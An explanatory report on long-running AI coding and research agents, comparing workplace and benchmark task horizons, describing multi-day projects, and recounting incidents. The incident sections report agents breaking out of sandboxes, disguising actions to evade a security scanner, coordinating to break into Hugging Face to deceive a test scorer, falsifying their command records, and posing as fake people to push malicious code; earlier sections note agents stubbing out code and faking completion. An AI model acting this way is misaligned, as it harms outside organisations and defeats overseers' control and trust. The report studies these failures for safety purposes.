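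Claude Code also stopped itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) and sometimes to request missing credentials or access (12%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In an unattended run, a question may hold up the work for hours, as the approval request did in the billing job, and a mistake the agent doesn't detect may never be corrected.

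Anthropic also analyzed almost a million tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified the calls, and a person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. This is an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figure was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for simple ones. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 6,000 tool calls would include 48 irreversible actions.

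A later Anthropic study extends the Claude Code data to April 2026, with about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. Its main question is whether people without coding experience can direct an agent. The Claude Code figures in both studies come from interactive sessions, so they are a poor guide to unsupervised work.

### Why workplace horizons are shorter

Naam argues that the records from OpenAI and Google discredit forecasts that rely on benchmarks. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting in the agents' favor. Benchmarks would predict a horizon of about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times longer, and about six hours at Google, 41 times longer.

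Naam inferred both of those longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. He used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The longest measured horizon he cites is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. These smaller ratios don't depend on extrapolation, but they probably understate the gap because the companies' records cover newer models.

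Much of the gap may come from using different people as the baseline for human time. METR's times are for newcomers, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates are for their own specialists, a 16-minute task at OpenAI could take up to 2 hours and 40 minutes on METR's scale. That would leave gaps of about three times at OpenAI and four times at Google.

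Unfamiliar code overlaps with this explanation. A company's private systems are mostly absent from a model's training data, so the agent has to learn them from the files, while the specialist already knows them. A human newcomer has the same disadvantage, and METR's human times already allow for it. Counting both reasons in full therefore counts part of the gap twice.

Stricter standards could also lower the published workplace success rates. Code can pass its tests and still be too slow or too tangled to use. OpenAI's classifier checks for a known outcome, so it may miss poor quality that a careful reviewer would reject.

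The choice of tasks could raise or lower the figures. Staff have good reason to give agents work that agents usually do well. They may also hand over problems they have already failed to solve themselves, because they lose little if the agent fails too.

### Allowing for bad requests

Some requests fail through no fault of the agent, because they are too vague, ask for something impossible or depend on a broken tool. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure to allow for such requests, and he reports that uncertainty about their number doesn't change his conclusions much. He concludes that agents perform far worse on real work than on benchmarks. He also concludes that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

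OpenAI's published rates are enough for a rough test of both. If, for example, 20% of requests at every length are impossible, the 46% success rate becomes 46/80, or 57.5%, on the requests that an agent could complete. The horizons in the table come from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the March and October rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| Impossible requests | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
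|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 minutes to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

Even if a fifth of all requests are impossible, the 80% horizon in October is still only 44 minutes, a twelfth of the nine hours that Naam's rule predicts. A much larger share of impossible requests is hard to believe, at least for monitoring tasks, because agents succeeded at 79% of them.

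Whether the gap is growing depends heavily on the adjustment for impossible requests. If no requests are assumed to be impossible, the 80% horizon doubles every 19 months, while METR's horizons double about every four. If 20% are assumed to be impossible, the 80% horizon doubles every six months and the 50% horizon keeps pace with METR's. The adjustment affects the 80% horizon most because no agent can exceed 80% success overall when a fifth of requests are impossible.

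The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the unadjusted horizon would be 28 minutes. If they had completed 38%, it would be less than seven minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.0 and 2.4 hours in either case, so it is a better basis for comparison. METR's 50% horizon for Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, about seven times longer. A tenfold difference between specialists and newcomers would be enough to explain that gap.

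### METR's side

METR never presented its horizons as a forecast of success on any particular company's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced them, argues that the trend would still matter if the absolute values were wrong by a factor of ten. If horizons double every four months, even an overestimate by a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 20 months. This argument holds only if horizons at work grow as fast as those on benchmarks, and seven months of records from one company can't show whether they do.

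METR has also investigated how much agents speed up research at Anthropic. It estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but Naam points to a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

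METR's estimate is compatible with low success rates. A researcher who starts four attempts and keeps the best one can work faster even with an agent that fails half the time. In an unattended run, nobody discards the bad attempts, so faster research is not evidence that the agents are safe to leave alone.

### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders cannot verify most of these figures. Anthropic had METR redact some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions. Google's safety report on Argon is 217 pages long, but Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he often could not tell what its scores meant. OpenAI has been more open about success rates than the others, but calls its own picture "still partial".

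The companies also measure different things, so we can't use their figures to rank them. OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether a task succeeded, while Anthropic mainly measures how long an agent works before it stops. Even comparing OpenAI's 16 minutes with Google's nine is unfair, because Naam adjusted only the OpenAI figure.

Few of the records cover tasks that would take a person close to a week. The longest tasks in OpenAI's headline figures take a person four to eight hours. Extending the unadjusted October curve to a 40-hour task gives a 13% chance of success, less than half the 29% implied by a 16-hour benchmark horizon. OpenAI said in September that, under human direction, its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That can be true even if most attempts fail, as long as the person directing the agent can tell which ones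 failed.

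## Accounts of projects that ran for days or months

Company statistics include few jobs as long as the invented billing migration, but engineers have described several real ones in detail. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a program he created, in another programming language. The work took 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

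### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Many of Bun's bugs came from memory that the program released too early, twice or never. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner kept Bun's design and asked for a close, file-by-file translation into Rust.

He first spent three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which wrote the conclusions into a porting guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one agent changed the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

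The agents needed a lot of steering. Two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared a copy of the code began to undo each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. When he asked them to make everything compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem went away within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for mistakes. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced it and left the code to the agents.

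The port was therefore a series of shorter jobs with an engineer present. The workflows averaged about five hours each if they ran one at a time, or 21 hours if four were always running.

Sumner also had an unusually good way to check the new code, because Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and could be run on both the Zig version and the Rust version. On Linux, the tests make almost 1.4 million separate comparisons. He merged the new code after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on all six platforms. Model use up to that point cost about $165,000 at list prices.

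The tests still missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, which are things that the rewrite broke, and his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list of files was inside an assertion, a check that programmers leave in their code. Zig always runs that line, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive, so the feature worked in test builds and failed for users. Another regression came from a temporary value of 64 that an agent had put in and nobody had replaced. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects hit.

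Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* tells the story largely in Sumner's words, so it adds little independent evidence. Better evidence is that Prisma, a database company, launched a service on the new version, and that Claude Code has run on it since June.

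### A compiler built by sixteen agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 in which agents started from scratch, whereas Bun's agents had a working program to copy. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents to write a C compiler that could build Linux. They worked for two weeks without internet access, and the project cost just under $20,000.

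There was no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with everyone else's and deleted the file. The harness then started a new session in a fresh container, an isolated environment with no memory of the previous session. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, which lasted at most 2.7 hours on average, assuming all 16 agents worked around the clock.

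Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in those files, and each agent could work on a different bug. The "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is accurate, because Carlini left the compiler to the agents but repeatedly redesigned the conditions they worked in.

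The finished compiler has 100,000 lines. It can build Linux for three families of processors and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. It also depends on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last steps of building a program were still buggy. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these faults but mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

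Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the LLVM compiler framework, read the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

### The browser that did not compile

Cursor, which makes coding software, ran its agents with much less supervision. Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of them spent close to a week building a web browser, FastRender, and wrote more than a million lines of code. He later told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026) that the number of agents peaked at about 2,000, and that people could stop a run but not steer it once it had begun. Of the three coding projects, this one came closest to a week of unattended work.

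In an earlier design, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks from a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other. They also avoided difficult tasks. Lin then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

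Cursor published its account on 14 January. Two days later, a programmer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code did not compile. An attempt to compile it ended with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. Agents had merged recent work even though it was failing automatic checks, and Cursor had not identified any version that worked. Embedding-shapes concluded that it had apparently never been possible to build the browser.

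Lin showed Willison a version of the browser that loaded Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably. JavaScript was off because an agent had disabled it while others were still building support for it. Lin said he had deliberately allowed small errors because requiring every commit to compile would have held up the other agents. He said the errors were usually fixed within a few commits and their number stayed stable. Some outside developers also got the browser to compile after making repairs or following revised instructions, according to *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, a digest of reporting by The Register. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works".

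These accounts are compatible. FastRender has nearly 30,000 commits, and Lin says the research project lasted about three weeks, an average of roughly 60 commits an hour. At that rate, the last 100 commits would cover less than two hours of work, or a few minutes at the peak. If 2,000 agents constantly add small errors and repair them, almost every version may be broken even though most of the code works. Embedding-shapes therefore showed that the published version was broken, but not that every earlier version was.

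The published version is what matters to anyone who plans to leave agents alone for a week. Lin's tolerance for errors may be sensible during a run, but at the end someone has to stop adding features and repair the code until it compiles, and Cursor published the code before anyone had done that.

The code also scored poorly on one outside measure of maintainability. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) counted over three million lines and rated them 1.3 out of 5, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. Embedding-shapes then spent three days directing a single agent, which produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines (Willison, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026). The two browsers have different features, so the comparison isn't like for like, but it is still a good reason not to measure progress by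 lines of code.

Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's researchers wanted to learn whether agents could work for days without drifting from the task, and that the answer was "mostly yes". That is a reasonable conclusion about endurance, but agents can stay on task for a week without delivering a working product.

### A shop with no test suite

Running a business gives an agent no feedback comparable to a compiler error, which reveals a mistake within seconds. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the creator of the Vending-Bench simulation, tested an agent in a real business in *Project Vend*. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

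The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and ignored an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and at one point it claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. Staff repeatedly talked it into discounts. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the employee discount, it announced that it would end discounts, then offered them again within days.

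The account balance provided some check on the shop agent, but a slow one, and a fall in the balance didn't show which decision had caused it. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added better tools and a second agent as manager. It also required the shop agent to look up costs and delivery times before making an offer. The losses mostly stopped, and Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to the required procedures. Staff could still talk the agents into bad ideas, including a contract for future deliveries of onions that would have been illegal under a 1958 American law.

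### Two research papers, both rejected

Research is even harder to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished AI papers, so that agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data no longer match what it was built for. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

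The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six days) and ask for more readable papers. Yet the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

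Most of the damage came from early decisions. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such approach would work. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000, and one declared itself finished with seven hours left, just after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again.

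The reviewing agents never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and the papers got duller with each round. A failing test usually points to something specific that an agent can fix, but if a reviewer objects that the experiments don't support the conclusion, the agent has to think of a better experiment. Checking and retrying greatly improves the odds of success in the calculations for a 40-hour job, but it accomplishes little when the agent can't act on the rejection.

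This is a small study, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, most of the same faults appeared. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

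### What kept the runs going

The five projects differed greatly in how much people did while the agents worked:

| Project | Run time | Agents | Cost of model use | What people did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 11 days | About 64 at the peak | $165,000 | Read output and corrected the workflows |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | Just under $20,000 | Redesigned the tests |
| Browser | About a week | About 2,000 at the peak | Not published | Could only stop the run |
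| Shop, first phase | About a month | 1 | Not published | Stocked the shelves and dealt with the agent as customers |
| Research papers | 6 days each | 1 lead agent each, with sub-agents | Under $1,500 each | Fixed a bug, extended the deadline, asked for a rewrite |

Their harnesses had more in common, and many of the methods appear in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025. It starts from three ways Anthropic saw long coding runs fail. An agent might attempt too much at once, run out of context halfway and leave broken, undocumented code. A later session might see how much was done and declare the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them as a user would.

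Anthropic addressed this by having one agent break the specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then completed one feature at a time and left notes for the next session. Small tasks allow frequent checks and let many agents work at once. Bun's first attempt at compiling produced about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents could divide among themselves. Carlini's agents could not divide up the Linux kernel until he found a way to test a few files at a time.

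In addition to progress files, agents use version control to record the code and undo bad changes. It can also be hazardous when agents share it. In the Bun port, Sumner banned all version-control commands except those for saving specific files.

Using fresh contexts is the least settled of these practices. Carlini used one for every session, and Lin still needed periodic fresh starts to prevent drift and tunnel vision. In the research experiment, a bug forced 14 context resets in one run and five in the other, with no obvious effect on the quality of the papers. Anthropic added resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish as it neared the end of its context window. The next model it tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't do this, so the resets served no purpose, which shows that harness advice can go out of date within months.

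The case for separate reviewers is stronger. Sumner's reviewers caught bugs in code that compiled and looked plausible, including one that freed the same memory twice. In the research experiment, sub-agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. Lin disagrees to some extent, and removed a quality-control agent from Cursor's project because it created more delays than it prevented. The code Cursor published didn't compile, although that doesn't prove the missing reviewer was the reason.

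None of these projects included a controlled test of its methods. For example, nobody ported Bun a second time without reviewers to measure how many more bugs got through. Osmani notes that a basic long-running agent takes an evening to build with a short script and a file of tasks. He says most of the work Google and Anthropic have done since is to make such agents recoverable, secure and observable.

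### Successes without a denominator

The Bun port shows that agents can translate half a million lines of working code in 11 days, given an excellent test suite and an engineer who watches closely. But one published success isn't enough to estimate how often such projects fail, because people who abandon a project after three days rarely write about it. If 20 teams each attempt a project with a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds and has something to publish, even though on average 18 of them fail.

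Several successes from one company are only slightly better evidence. Anthropic reports that its developers used agents to migrate ten code packages, including Bun, in about a month. Even if those ten were the only attempts, a method that fails 26% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all ten times. If there were other, uncounted attempts, the failure rate could be much higher. Kirgis and colleagues make the same objection to AI companies that announce when a conference accepts a paper by an agent, because a company can cheaply submit many papers and never mention the rejections.

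Unchecked claims are weaker still. S4 Capital, an advertising group, has claimed that agents worked for 36 to 48 hours while "not making mistakes". Confirming this would require searching up to two days of output for mistakes, using a standard that could find them. Sumner had more than a million automatic comparisons and two reviewers for every change, and 19 regressions still got through. Without a similar effort, S4 Capital can only say that nobody noticed any mistakes.

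Accounts of failures have the same limitation as accounts of successes. The two rejected papers show that agents can do all the engineering for a study and still produce bad research, but not that they always will. The model tested in the shop's first month is now far out of date.

Carlini's account is the most useful in this respect because he has given the same project to successive models. Earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. The account covers only one project, chosen by an employee of the company that makes the models, but readers can see how the earlier models failed and how recently.

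## Incidents with long-running agents

An agent left alone may take actions nobody authorized. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents they were testing had done so, in several cases affecting outside organizations. Some of these agents continued for days, and the people in charge usually found out late.

### A result posted in public

The model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods had already disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI also tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR used for its expenditure horizon, and the model found a method that sharply cut the number of training steps. It was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat system, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

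The sandbox should have prevented this. According to OpenAI, the model took an hour to find a way out, whereas earlier models had given up. The conflicting instructions explain why it tried to post publicly, but not why it broke out of the sandbox to do so.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, though it doesn't say how soon it noticed. Other contestants had already read the submission by then. Six later record entries cite it, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 submitted when another company tested the model on the contest. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not make the method secret again.

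In a second case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past it. It hid none of this from the user and explained its purpose in its comments.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored it after training the model further and adding a monitor that follows the whole run. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards missed only actions that OpenAI judged to be low severity. That rating seems too low for one of them, an attempt to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine, which failed only because the command timed out.

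OpenAI published this account on 20 July and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its staff found evidence that other agents had broken into another company during tests without those safeguards.

### How a message board led to an intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It relied on a sandbox without direct internet access to contain them.

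The incident began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an OpenAI agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't reach, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet by breaking into an internal server that supplied agents with software.

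On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on a server asking others to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet.

People at OpenAI saw parts of this well before the intrusion. An internal team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the board again, and they traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, but responders discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had crashed the server. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't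 realize that agents in separate runs were working together.

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed publicly, and shared them on a new message board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

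### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate on its premises for six days. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

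Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not produce a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also inspect their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, so they put most of their effort into deceiving it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

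The agents broke into another company to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. The flags they already had would have passed.

OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's more detailed explanation rests on the agents' own messages and reasoning. Better protection for the answers would remove the motive OpenAI describes but not the one METR found.

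Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Some agents also ran experiments for the group even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments from 9 July to 11 July.

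METR's evidence has limits. Its investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in that analysis and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own commands, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so most of what we know about the detection delay comes from OpenAI.

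### Nine days to recognition

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert went off at OpenAI because agents had begun breaking into its own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request, because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials in response to the attack.

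The company therefore recognized the intrusion nine days after it began and seven days after it ended. OpenAI hadn't stopped the attack. A large share of the agents' runs had ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

The delay is longer if we count from earlier events. By then, the agents had been back on the internet for 12 days, and the first note on the message board was 69 days old. Someone at OpenAI had known about the board since late May. Several people each saw part of the problem, but nobody put the parts together and stopped the tests. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

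Four people familiar with OpenAI's training process told Reuters that the company often runs many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to monitor all the data, according to the Hindustan Times's summary of the report. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them. One may be the date of the first contact between the companies, which Reuters put at around 20 July.

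### Ten runs out of 122

Like accounts of successful projects, most incident reports leave out how many other runs there were. The best exception is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI gave agents based on seven models a hard hacking challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the models' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

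| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

With so few runs, the underlying rate for Mythos 5 could be from about 11% to 35%. Even that range assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

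That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It invented people who vouched for the code and wrote to the project's maintainers under false names. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, and a second fake account backed up the denial. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Willison (2026) describes a 34.5-hour timeline of the case.

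AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so they went undetected for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

Willison finds the outcome "entirely unsurprising", since AISI gave hacking agents an open connection and turned off their filters. The 10 runs out of 122 are not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, five of the models did nothing similar under much the same conditions. They may have been better behaved, or less capable of thinking up such a plan.

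### Shorter cases

In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was testing agents that managed her email from a computer in her home. She had told them to ask for confirmation before acting. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In Yue's real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything. She noticed almost immediately and ran to the computer to stop it, but she still lost the inbox.

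Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, according to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026). But the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

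The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July, so the longest detection delay was about three months. The evidence was in Anthropic's old transcripts, but nobody searched them for it until after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. The search took at most nine days.

According to Willison (2026), Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found the incidents in six, four of which affected the same organization. That is about one run in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. The two rates measure different things, since AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes, whereas Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into a real system. AISI also gave every agent a working internet connection, while Anthropic searched every run in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet.

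Two further cases became public in September: access to a Medicare portal in June and an incident at OpenAI on 20 September.

The cases with more detail compare as follows:

| Case and task | Limit crossed | How long it lasted | Who noticed | Detection delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's persistent model, training contest | Left its sandbox and posted results publicly | An hour to get out | OpenAI | Not given | Rivals used the method; OpenAI paused access |
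| Hugging Face, hacking test | Left the sandbox and broke into another company | 3 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days | Agents took code and data; OpenAI shut the model down |
| AISI, hacking test | Acted against real people and projects | Up to 3 days | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days | The most serious attempts failed |
| Anthropic, hacking tests | Entered the systems of three organizations | Six runs, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in a later search | Up to about 3 months | Real breaches, which Anthropic disclosed |
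| Meta researcher, email | Deleted messages without asking | One episode, after weeks of trials | The user | Almost none | She lost the inbox |

### Whether length was a cause

These incidents have at least three causes, and a long run contributes to each in a different way. Yue's agent lost an instruction. It had worked safely in a test inbox for weeks, which suggests that the number of days didn't cause the failure. The real inbox differed in some way, perhaps in the amount of mail. A large inbox could fill an agent's context window in an afternoon, and in the experiments on compaction, agents often broke restrictions that a summary had left out. If that happened to Yue's agent, the length of the transcript contributed to the failure but the run time didn't.

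Anthropic's three incidents came from misconfigured tests. A model that is told to hack a simulated network but has access to a real one can do damage in its first hour. Shorter runs would have left less time for damage but would not have corrected the setup.

Run length matters most when an agent persists towards a goal. OpenAI's model needed an hour to leave its sandbox, so a run that stopped after half an hour would have ended with the results still private. The best evidence comes from ExploitGym, where OpenAI varied how much reasoning each agent could do. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

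Task difficulty also mattered a great deal, because an agent that can finish its work has little reason to look for a way around the rules. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

More reasoning may have led to more participation because an agent becomes more likely to overstep in any given hour the longer it fails. Or the hourly chance may be constant, and a longer run gives the agent more opportunities. At a constant 2% an hour, an agent stuck on an impossible task would overstep in 38% of one-day runs and 91% of five-day runs. OpenAI's results fit both explanations.

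A longer run on an impossible task is riskier whether or not the hazard rises during the run. As with ordinary failures, restarts alone would help only if it does rise. Stopping the agent and telling someone that it is stuck would help in both cases.

Earlier OpenAI models often did roughly that, by giving up and returning to the user. Developers have good reason to train this out of a model, because difficult research requires many failed attempts. But this training can also teach bad habits. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model and found that the model increasingly probed parts of its environment it wasn't meant to use. This sometimes solved the task, and the training then rewarded it. Some of the behavior in the long runs may therefore have come from training.

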